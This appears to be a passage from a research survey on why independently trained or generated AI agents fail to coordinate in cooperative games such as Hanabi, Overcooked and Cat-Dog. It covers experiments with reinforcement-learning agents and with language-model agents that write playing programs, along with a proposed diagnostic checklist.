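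Forkel and colleagues found a related pattern in Hanabi, where agents trained with different coefficients played almost perfectly together if both coefficients were high and close to each other. This could be because the agents' habits changed gradually with the coefficient, although wider state coverage could also contribute. Agents without memory needed much higher coefficients than agents with memory. Forkel and colleagues suggest this is because agents that see only the latest observation must rely on very specialised signals.

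Even a setting that researchers use to reduce noise can change the gap. PPO estimates whether an action was better than expected, partly by using a critic, a network that predicts future returns. The estimate depends more on the critic when the parameter $\lambda$ is lower. If the critic happens to overrate one of two equivalent signals, it can push the agents towards that signal.

With the entropy coefficient at 0.05, Forkel and colleagues' Hanabi agents averaged 7.94 in cross-play at $\lambda = 0.5$, 16.18 at 0.8 and 24.48 at 0.9, while self-play stayed between 24.4 and 24.5. At $\lambda = 1$, both scores fell to 14.96. Cross-play was 20.09 at $\lambda = 0$, so it did not rise steadily between 0 and 0.9, and some of these averages have standard errors above 7.

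If biased estimates do cause the gap, an error in training leads a run to adopt an arbitrary convention, which later clashes with another run's. Better estimates would then close the gap, and Other-Play might too. Researchers who each tried only one remedy could attribute the same agents' failure to different causes.

### Methods that vary the partner

Training with more varied partners raises the same problem, because a new partner both has unfamiliar habits and creates unfamiliar states. Some methods also produce failures unrelated to ordinary self-play.

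One way to obtain varied partners is to reward agents for doing well with themselves and badly with each other. Lauffer and colleagues tested two methods of this kind in Cramped Room. Their agents averaged 220 and 240 in self-play but only 2 and 1.25 in cross-play, because agents in mixed teams stood in front of the plates so that nobody could finish a soup, as recordings showed. One of the methods used mixed-play, which its designers developed to prevent this kind of sabotage.

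Lauffer and colleagues' remedy, rational policy gradient, requires every agent's policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner. Each agent trains with a private partner called a manipulator and learns only to earn as much as possible with it. The manipulator adjusts its own play to steer what the agent learns next. With $m$ agents, the manipulators try to maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[J(\pi_i,\pi_i)-\frac{\beta}{m-1}\sum_{j\neq i}J(\pi_i,\pi_j)\right],$$

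where $\beta$, set to 0.25, controls how strongly they try to lower cross-play. The researchers discard the manipulators after training.

In Cramped Room, these agents scored 240 in both self-play and cross-play, even though the manipulators had an incentive to make them incompatible. This is good evidence that the other methods' near-zero scores in that kitchen came from sabotage rather than incompatible conventions.

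Lauffer and colleagues also used manipulators to look for weaknesses in a finished self-play agent, and found a partner that reduced its score in Cramped Room from 240 to 4.6. The agent's policy relied on both cooks moving round each other clockwise, but the new partner moved anticlockwise, and each waited for the other to get out of the way. The partner's habit was reasonable, since it would have worked with a different teammate. So ordinary runs can have almost no gap in a kitchen where a serious clash is possible, because they share a habit.

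In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, agents trained with rational policy gradient had much higher cross-play scores than self-play agents, including those with high entropy. As with other training on varied partners, the improvement does not show what caused the original gap. Lauffer and colleagues also had the rational policy gradient agents spend a small part of their training with the other agents in their group, so that test partners would not put them in completely unfamiliar situations.

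Kang and colleagues' state-blocking method, which trains partners to avoid certain states, had its most striking result in Multi-Destination Spread. In this game, four agents start in the centre of a five-by-five grid and must reach four different goals, which they can divide in 24 ways. Ordinary self-play agents averaged 990 with their own partners and 77 with new ones, while state-blocking agents averaged 982 and 957.

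Each agent in this game can see the others, so it can adapt if it recognises where the others are going. The method's success shows that one policy can work with many partners here. As in Overcooked, this leaves open how much of the original failure came from brittleness, especially since the method also adds random actions.

Kang and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time in Counter Circuit, where the full method had raised cross-play by 136 points. Cross-play fell by 130 points without blocked partners and by 99 without ordinary self-play partners. The losses add up to 229, far more than the whole gain, because each kind of partner is much more useful when the other is present, and removing one component at a time counts this joint benefit twice.

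### A two-by-two experiment

Researchers can measure joint effects directly by training four groups of agents: one with ordinary self-play, one with wider state coverage added, one with symmetry control added, and one with both. Hu and colleagues' Other-Play method, which randomly relabels one partner, can supply the symmetry control when the game's symmetries are known. Researchers can widen coverage by starting training from varied states, without a shared buffer.

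The groups need the same network, number of training steps and entropy coefficient. They should also share one self-play threshold, low enough to keep teams that gave up a convention. Researchers should report how many runs in each group pass it.

Gessler and colleagues trained three of these four groups in OvercookedV2, though with a shared buffer and different settings for Other-Play. In Demo Cook Simple, the mean cross-play score was 36 for ordinary self-play, 112 with state augmentation and 47 with Other-Play. If the two improvements added up, agents trained with both would score about 123. A score near 112 would mean that Other-Play adds little once agents have wider coverage, while one well above 123 would mean that each treatment makes the other more effective.

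Results from two laboratories happen to form another two-by-two comparison in the same kitchen. Gessler and colleagues gave their agents a view of the kitchen that kept fixed positions on the map. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play* replaced it with a view centred on the agent.

| View of the kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Other-Play |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed map positions | 36 | 47 |
| Centred on the agent | 104 | 117 |

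The paper attributes Other-Play's higher score to the new view, which stopped agents from forming conventions around fixed positions. But ordinary agents improved by nearly as much. Other-Play added 11 points with one view and 13 with the other, so the two changes appear to work independently. This evidence is only suggestive, because the laboratories also used different networks and inputs, and the scores in the bottom row have standard errors of 18 and 11.

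Researchers also need to check what each treatment changed. Other-Play can expose agents to more states, because a relabelled partner acts in new ways. In every group, researchers can test agents from a fixed set of unfamiliar states and measure how much a team's return falls when they relabel one partner. If Other-Play improves performance from the unfamiliar states, its effect on cross-play does not come from symmetry control alone.

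The same design could help explain the effect of entropy if researchers trained all four groups again with a higher entropy coefficient. If higher entropy helped the ordinary group and the agents with symmetry control but not those with wider coverage, it would probably work by widening coverage. The reverse pattern would suggest that it works by changing conventions. If it raised self-play and cross-play scores equally in all four groups, it would probably be improving training in general.

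### How the order of treatments changes the answer

Here is an invented set of results from screened runs, with a self-play score of 160 in every group:

| Mean cross-play | No symmetry control | Symmetry control |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary coverage** | 40 | 70 |
| **Wider coverage** | 60 | 150 |

The original gap is 120, and the two treatments together remove 110 of it. If researchers widen coverage first, it adds 20 points, and symmetry control then adds 90. If they start with symmetry control, it adds 30 points and wider coverage adds 80. Averaging over the two orders gives

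$$\text{coverage: } \frac{(60-40)+(150-70)}{2}=50, \qquad \text{symmetry control: } \frac{(70-40)+(150-60)}{2}=60.$$

This average, which game theorists call the Shapley value, has the convenient property that the shares add up to the total improvement. But it hides the most useful result. The treatments add 20 and 30 points separately, so the other 60 points appear only when researchers use both:

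$$150-60-70+40=60.$$

Such a result could occur in a kitchen with a hidden recipe. A cook can serve the wrong soup because it misunderstands its partner's signal or because it can't continue from where the partner left off. If researchers fix only one of these two problems, most orders still fail. The average gives each treatment half of the joint benefit, but this split is only a rule for sharing credit and doesn't describe how the agents fail.

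Knowing that brittleness caused 50 of the 120 points in this gap (42%) would therefore be little help in deciding what to do next. Wider coverage alone would remove only 20 points (17%), but for agents that already had symmetry control, it would remove 80 of the remaining 90.

The small guessing games show another problem with percentages. The ideal results below use ten buttons and a wall that costs 3.

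| Game | Neither | Coverage only | Symmetry control only | Both | Average share of coverage | Average share of symmetry control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Game | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Cat-Dog game | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The division works well in Cat-Dog, where only symmetry control helps. In the Button Game, it gives half the credit to symmetry control even though brittle policies cause the entire gap. Relabelling makes Alice press different buttons, so Bob learns all the bulbs, and either treatment alone closes the gap. The shares measure the effects of treatments, and a treatment can work by fixing a problem it was not designed for.

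With more than two treatments, the entire improvement can come from their joint effect. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play* combines Other-Play, information about where the partner is looking, and a training signal that directs attention to relevant objects. In the Card Alignment Game, agents with all three components matched cards in 82% of mixed games. Removing any one component reduced this to the chance level of 20%. Each component would receive a third of the credit, even though any two have no effect without the third.

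Joint effects are also harder to measure than average shares. If each of the four scores in a two-by-two experiment has an independent standard error of 15, each average share also has a standard error of 15, but the joint effect has a standard error of 30. The 60-point joint effect in the invented example would be only two standard errors from zero. Researchers should therefore publish all four cross-play scores with their errors and the matching self-play scores, so readers can see how much any percentage depends on the order.

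### A checklist for diagnosing a gap

The cheapest tests come first, and the later ones are easier to interpret once the earlier ones have ruled out simpler explanations.

| Step | Test | What the result allows researchers to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare each run's self-play score with a threshold based on the task. | A low score means that training failed or stopped at a poor strategy. It is too early to diagnose that run's coordination. |
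| 2 | Measure cross-play in both role assignments, with errors based on the number of independent runs. | If there is no clear gap, these runs are compatible. They may still fail with other partners. |
| 3 | Repeat the comparison without the runs that failed step 1, and look for blocks in the matrix. | If the gap disappears, weak runs caused it. Blocks with different self-play scores may be different local optima. |
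| 4 | Restart the original teams from states in which mixed teams failed. | If agents see everything and have no memory, a team that fails where another recovers is brittle. If all original teams recover throughout the episode, a clash of habits is more likely. |
| 5 | Retrain on varied states without a shared buffer, and compare the runs' habits before and after. | If cross-play recovers while habits still differ, brittleness explains much of the loss. If the habits now match, a shared convention may explain the recovery. |
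| 6 | In the retrained agents, relabel one partner or swap a suspected signal. | A large drop shows that the team relies on an arbitrary choice. If two runs respond to the same familiar signal in opposite ways, their conventions are incompatible. |
| 7 | Train the four groups of the two-by-two experiment. | If the effects add up, researchers can estimate a separate contribution for each treatment. Otherwise, they should report its effect both alone and after the other treatment. |
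| 8 | Pair the improved agents with partners from a different training method. | If they fail, the improvement may depend on habits that runs of one method share. Steps 4 to 6 can then help explain the new failures. |

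## Diagnosing coordination failures between language-model agents

A language model can play a cooperative game without practice by reading a description of the rules, then either choosing each move itself or writing a program that plays. Such agents can fail to coordinate for the same three reasons as trained ones, but researchers first have to decide what counts as a run when there is no training.

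### One generation in place of one training run

Hayler and colleagues count each answer a model generates as one run. Their code agents write a Python program that covers both roles. Self-play pairs the two halves of one program, and cross-play combines halves of programs written separately by the same model or by different ones. Their text agents receive a new prompt before every move and never settle on a plan for both roles. For them, self-play only means that two instances of one model play together, and their choices may not be compatible.

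Both kinds of agent played nine small games, each isolating one difficulty, such as finding a safe fallback, forming a convention over several rounds or breaking a tie between identical players. The prompts included a notice that partners would be generated independently and an instruction to play in a way that would suit them. Even so, pairs of text agents running GPT-5.2 or Grok 4.1 Fast had high failure rates in seven of the nine games.

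### Opposite conventions that both seem natural

In Hayler and colleagues' main version of the Cat-Dog game, removing the wall lowers the score by 5, so careful players can always score 5. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that neither meaning of the light was better, then chose "on" for a cat, reasoning that an action usually stands for the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, wrote that the natural meaning of the light was a dog. Both agents treated the light as a signal but gave it opposite meanings. Their written reasoning is much stronger evidence of incompatible conventions than the score of −10. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but in the open-weight models that the researchers could inspect, the reasoning before each answer closely matched the stated reasons.

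Other text agents failed because their signals carried no information. When the researchers prompted each model 100 times from the same position, Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Ministral-14B turned the light on whether the animal was a cat or a dog. Two instances of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 together, so these agents were suboptimal regardless of how other models interpreted the light.

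The code agents did well in self-play, which makes their conventions easier to see:

| Model | Self-play | Cross-play, same model | Cross-play, other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |

Each same-model average comes from only three pairs of programs, so the exact values are uncertain. Still, the results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro suggest that the usual cross-play test can miss coordination failures. Programs generated separately by the same model agreed almost perfectly, so the test shows no gap, yet these programs lost points on average when paired with programs by other models.

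Many of the programs relied on an ordering that looked principled. Some put cat before dog and "on" before "off", so they turned the light on for a cat. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so they left the light off for a cat.

### Changing the words without changing the game

Agents trained from scratch never see the words "cat" or "on", so renaming them has no effect. Renaming is an easy way to test whether a language model's policy depends on the game's description as well as its rules. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "on" and "off" with a red and a blue light, GPT models removed the wall more often. Qwen3-14B, which had removed it nearly every time, bailed out more often, and did so even more when the researchers translated the game into German. Translation can also reverse an alphabetical convention, because the German word for dog, *Hund*, comes before the word for cat, *Katze*.

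The researchers then told the agents that their partner was an identical copy of the same model. A model that consistently identified the same convention as the natural one could have used this information to earn 10. Instead, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of trials, down from about 75%, and began turning the light on for both animals. It acted as if it shared a convention with its copy, even though it had no convention to share.

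Shared words can also solve a coordination problem that the rules leave open. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, Alice holds card 1 or card 2 and plays A, B or C. Playing B guarantees 8 points. She can earn 10 by using A and C to tell Bob which card she holds, but either assignment works, just as in Cat-Dog. Most programs matched A with 1 and C with 2, and pairs of programs written by different models averaged 9.53. The original Tiny Hanabi has a single best policy, because only the reverse assignment always earns 10. Some programs used it, but others kept to alphabetical order, so the average between models was 6.48.

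### Two causes on one bridge

Both suboptimality and a clash of roles appear in Brittle Bridge, a game in which the bridge collapses if both agents stay on it too long. The agents lose 1,000 points if it collapses and 1 point each turn, so the best possible score is −9.

DeepSeek V3.2's programs averaged −598 in self-play. One of them chose a leader by comparing the players' past moves alphabetically. This rule cannot pick anyone if both players have made the same moves so far, so the program can fail even when its partner is a copy of itself.

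Grok 4.1 Fast's programs scored a perfect −9 in self-play, and GPT-5.2's averaged −13. In Grok's programs, player 0 crosses first and player 1 waits until player 0 is almost across. In GPT-5.2's, either player can go first, and both use random delays until only one of them has stepped onto the bridge. Hayler and colleagues describe these role assignments as incompatible. If GPT-5.2's program is player 1, it may step onto the bridge just as Grok's player 0 sets off without checking for the other player.

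That clash cannot have destroyed the bridge often. GPT-5.2's programs averaged −24 with programs by the four other models, and if even one in ten of their games with Grok's programs had ended in a collapse, that average would have been below −30. Grok's programs averaged −173 with other models' programs. GPT-5.2's program also has an emergency rule that sends the player nearer the start back to land. Its caution lowered its self-play score by about 4 points but probably prevented much larger losses with new partners.

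A low self-play score can be misleading when a game requires players to act differently. In the Permuted Levers game, two players have ten attempts to pull the same one of five levers, but each sees the levers in a different order. Claude Opus 4.5's programs averaged 2.27 in self-play and 9.18 with other programs by the same model. Two copies of one program may keep switching to the lever the other just pulled and so never match, while two different programs can settle on the same lever. The usual screening by self-play score would have discarded these programs as suboptimal.

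### Shared written principles

Hayler and colleagues also added a short text to every language model agent's prompt, as a counterpart to the shared learning rule of zero-shot coordination. They instructed agents to reject any policy that uses a signal with an equally good alternative, or a role assignment that the players could swap.

In Cat-Dog, text agents running GPT-5.2 or Grok 4.1 Fast then removed the wall every time and earned 5, while GPT-5 mini averaged between 4.5 and 4.9. Code agents' cross-play score between models rose from −0.51 to 4.46, while their self-play score fell from 9.75 to 5.50. Other methods that give up a convention also gain in cross-play and lose in self-play. In most of the other games, the text did little to close the gap between code agents.

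The ban on arbitrary roles also did harm where a convention would have helped. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, cross-play between models fell from 9.53 to 7.10, below the 8 points that players can secure without any convention. On the bridge, the average score for Grok's text agents improved from −150 to −16, but the share of games in which they lost at least 20 points rose from 14% to 30%. This happened because each agent waited for the other to go first, and two identical players had no way to decide under the ban who should.

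An automated search then produced a shorter principle, which is to prefer actions that remain reasonable under several interpretations a partner might have. The search used only Cat-Dog and Brittle Bridge, with Grok 4.1 Fast writing the programs. This principle also helped Grok's text agents more than the handwritten one did.

Newer models gave mixed results without such help. As Alice in Cat-Dog, Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low reasoning effort but did so in 74% of trials at high effort. Grok 4.5's rate rose from 26% to 49%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 11%, far below the older GPT-5.2. More reasoning lowered the average score of the small model GPT-5 mini from 3.23 to 0.86, because it more often settled on a convention that it wrongly assumed its partner shared.

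### Programs refined through self-play

Chirra and colleagues obtained much better results by letting newer models test their programs. Each model worked for up to two hours in a coding environment where it could edit files, run games and revise its program. It had no access to the simulator's source code or the internet. Its only feedback came from self-play, and it never encountered another run's program. The researchers reworded the instructions for each run, but always told the model to keep the program it predicted would do best with independently written partners, even if another scored higher in self-play. The finished program then played without the model.

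The table gives average self-play and cross-play scores for six runs per model, with 1,024 games for each pairing. The first six rows are kitchens from OvercookedV2.

| Game | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 138, 137 | 134, 134 | 139, 130 | 116, 82 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 152, 150 | 158, 130 | 147, 130 | 105, 105 |
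| Test-Time Simple | 161, 155 | 174, 172 | 172, 168 | 54, 8 |
| Test-Time Wide | 214, 177 | 231, 218 | 209, 120 | 67, 4 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 198, 191 | 200, 196 | 198, 197 | 77, 85 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 213, 211 | 212, 203 | 202, 193 | 112, 110 |
| Yokai, 9 cards, memory aid | 7.5, 7.3 | 7.0, 7.0 | 6.0, 5.6 | 1.5, 0.7 |
| Yokai, 9 cards, no memory aid | 6.3, 6.5 | 7.1, 6.9 | 5.2, 5.2 | 0.7, 0.3 |
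| Yokai, 16 cards, memory aid | 8.2, 8.0 | 8.4, 8.0 | 6.1, 4.2 | 0.4, 0.0 |

In Gessler and colleagues' experiments, no method had averaged more than 112 in cross-play in any of these kitchens. The earlier methods had barely scored in the two harder versions of Yokai.

GPT-5.6 Luna, a much weaker model, was clearly suboptimal in Demo Cook Simple. Its programs did no worse with each other than with themselves, but they earned less than half as much as the stronger models' programs. In Test-Time Wide, they also had a gap of 63 between self-play and cross-play, so better programming alone might not be enough there. Luna also showed signs of weak programming in Hanabi, where its self-play score fell from 13.8 to 1.5 when the researchers gave it a written set of conventions to implement.

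Among the strong models, Claude Opus 5 has the largest gap between self-play and cross-play scores, at 89 points in Test-Time Wide. It scored 209 in self-play, close to GPT-6 Astra, so a general weakness at the game, the equivalent of suboptimal training, does not explain the loss. Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 218 in cross-play, so programs can do well with unfamiliar partners in this kitchen. The scores do not show whether Opus 5's programs use signals that new partners never learn to interpret (incompatible conventions) or mishandle situations that never arise in self-play (brittle policies). Researchers could test this more easily than with neural networks, because a program's signals are written in its code and its memory is a set of named values. They could restart a failed game with that memory intact, or change one signal and observe how the partner responds.

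### What self-play feedback improves

Ordinary training with self-play feedback creates a gap between self-play and cross-play scores, but refining programs with the same feedback improved cross-play. Refinement seems to have fixed mostly ordinary mistakes in programs that were already compatible. Chirra and colleagues compared their finished programs with ones that the same models wrote in a single answer. GPT-6 Astra's single-answer programs had gaps of 8 points or less in all six kitchens. In Test-Time Simple, for example, they averaged 117 in self-play and 119 in cross-play, and refinement raised these scores to 161 and 155.

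Refinement can also make programs more specialised. In Test-Time Wide, it raised Astra's self-play score from 190 to 214, while the cross-play score fell from 185 to 177. The fall is within the margin of error, but the gap between self-play and cross-play grew from 4 to 37.

When asked to maximise only their self-play scores, more capable models achieved higher scores but also larger gaps. Written programs are therefore not inherently compatible. Strong models can produce either specialised or adaptable policies, depending on the instructions.

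### Conventions that form during play

Hayler and colleagues' Ad-Hoc Conventions game, a repeated version of Cat-Dog, shows why a fixed convention fails where an adaptable one can succeed. Alice and Bob play ten rounds, with levers in place of animals and shapes in place of the light. After each round, Bob learns which lever was correct. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote a program that follows the order in the prompt, so a square means the blue lever. Gemini 3 Pro's program uses alphabetical order, so a circle means blue. Neither program changes its convention during the game. If Alice follows one program and Bob the other, Bob guesses wrong in all ten rounds and the team scores −100, although the first round gives him enough information to correct his guesses.

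If Bob instead bails out for 0.5 in the first round, notes what the shape meant and uses that meaning for the other nine rounds, the team earns

$$0.5 + 9\cdot 10 = 90.5.$$

A shared convention would earn 100, and revealing the correct lever every time would earn 50. Memory and feedback therefore reduce the points lost by having no shared convention from 50 to 9.5. The written principles against arbitrary signals instead lowered text agents' scores here. Grok's average fell from 95.8 to 50 because the agents revealed the lever in every round.

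Agents can also use incompatible methods to learn a convention. In a harder version of the game, Alice presses buttons without knowing which shape each one shows to Bob. When Gemini 3 Pro plays Bob, it treats Alice's first press as a signal for the correct lever. When Grok plays Alice, it spends the first two rounds pressing the buttons in a fixed order, regardless of which lever is correct. If the two are paired in these roles, Bob's first inference is wrong half the time.

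The programs in Chirra and colleagues' experiment cope better because they treat a partner's meaning as uncertain. In OvercookedV2's Test-Time kitchens, they can use the feedback on deliveries to work it out. In one of Claude Fable 5.1's programs for Test-Time Wide, the informed cook stands on the left for one recipe and on the right for the other. The other cook considers 17 explanations of its partner's behaviour, including that it carries no useful signal. If $w_h$ is the weight on explanation $h$ and $e$ is what the cook has just observed, the update is roughly

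$$w_h' = \frac{w_h\,P(e\mid h)}{\sum_k w_k\,P(e\mid k)}.$$

The cook gives more weight to explanations that fit the partner's signals around deliveries and chooses a dish accordingly. The sender in this program never changes its signal.

In other programs, both sides adapt. One written by GPT-6 Astra places a marker, watches which ingredient the cook adds, and reuses markers that worked. If the marker changes while food is in the pot, the cook treats the change as a correction. A sender written by Claude Fable 5.1 tries another arrangement if the pot stays empty for 20 steps, or if the cook adds the wrong ingredient after the signal has been in place for 10 steps. It switches at most four times per game, which limits the risk that both partners keep revising their codes in response to each other.

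These results show that the earlier failures in the Test-Time kitchens came partly from a lack of practice in learning from a partner, and not only from a true coordination challenge. Gessler and colleagues' neural networks had memory and received the same feedback about deliveries, so they could in principle have learned a partner's signals. Self-play gave them little reason to, because their training partner already used the same signals.

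Whether a task poses a true coordination challenge depends on its payoffs and on what agents can observe, remember and assume in common. In the Demo Cook kitchens, one cook can infer the recipe from an ingredient that the other puts in the pot. In the Test-Time kitchens, an agent without memory could not connect a signal with a later delivery. One-shot Cat-Dog offers no such feedback, so agents can use the light only if they share an assumption about what it means. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, common labels supplied a shared assumption. A claim that a task forces strangers to lose points should therefore state these conditions.

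### Shared pretraining as a confound

Shared assumptions also make cross-play between language models harder to interpret. Unlike two reinforcement-learning runs, two outputs of one language model come from the same weights and share any habits the model learned from its pretraining text. A high cross-play score could mean that the agents can handle unfamiliar partners, or that their partners were fairly familiar. For example, GPT-5.2's Cat-Dog programs averaged 9.54 with each other but −3.03 with other models' programs.

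Studies of open-ended writing provide similar evidence, though they measure text rather than play. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found an average similarity of 0.857 between answers from one model and 0.750 between answers from different models. Rewording the prompt lowers similarity only a little, from 0.821 for repeated answers to one prompt to 0.781 across paraphrases in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that models differ much more in wording than in content, so different wording can hide similar content.

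These figures overstate how similar the models' ideas are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) calculated that answers to the same prompt have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when their ideas differ, because they share a topic, language and style.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on coordination games in which each had to pick the same answer as an unseen partner. The models often matched or outperformed people, and models from the same family agreed with each other more. But people did clearly better on one of the two sets of questions, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often produced a long argument and then chose the first option in a shuffled list, which works only if both players see the list in the same order.

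Pairing models from different families is a stricter test of compatibility than pairing generations of one model. In Chirra and colleagues' tests on OvercookedV2 and Yokai, programs written by different models scored higher together than runs of the best earlier method did with each other. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 made the best pair, while some other pairs still had gaps. This is good evidence that compatibility extends beyond one set of weights. Shared training data remains a confound, because many leading models probably learned from overlapping collections of web text, as *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) notes.

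The models might also have read about the benchmark. Chirra and colleagues asked them to name the six OvercookedV2 kitchens, explain the difficulty in each and draw the layouts. GPT-6 Astra named none and scored zero on the difficulties and the drawings. Claude Fable 5.1 named all six, but no model drew a layout exactly. Astra's cross-play score averaged 170 over the six kitchens and Fable's averaged 176, so knowing the benchmark seems to have made little difference. Memorised solutions are an unlikely explanation for these scores, although a model may still use knowledge that it cannot recall when asked.

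Results from two new kitchens support that conclusion. In one, Astra's programs averaged 74 in self-play and 66 in cross-play, while ordinary self-play training gave 90 and 31. In the other, Astra's programs averaged 81 in self-play and 77 in cross-play, while ordinary self-play training gave 80 and 36.

Neither check rules out general habits, such as linking the left side with the first recipe. Astra's signalling program for Test-Time Simple starts with a code based on position and changes it if the partner responds wrongly, so both habit and learning may contribute to its success. Chirra and colleagues' reworded prompts kept the same task specification. To separate habit from learning, researchers could mirror the kitchen and renumber the ingredients for one partner only. If the agents still coordinated in cross-play, their programs would not depend on shared labels.

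Shared habits are useful when designers know that their agents will be paired with similar models. Chirra and colleagues also point out that people rely on a common understanding of actions when they meet strangers. The habits become a problem when researchers treat agreement between models as evidence of how well they will coordinate with other partners.

In Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues paired their programs with a bot that hobbyists wrote to follow a published set of human conventions. The programs written by GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 21.9 in self-play but 7.4 with this bot. When Sol received the conventions in writing and wrote new programs, the average with the bot rose to 18.5, while the self-play average fell to 18.6. Since self-play scores fell, better general play cannot explain the rise, so incompatible conventions probably caused most of the original loss. Agents trained with high entropy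 averaged 24.4 with each other, 4.4 with this bot and 11.6 with bots trained on games between people.
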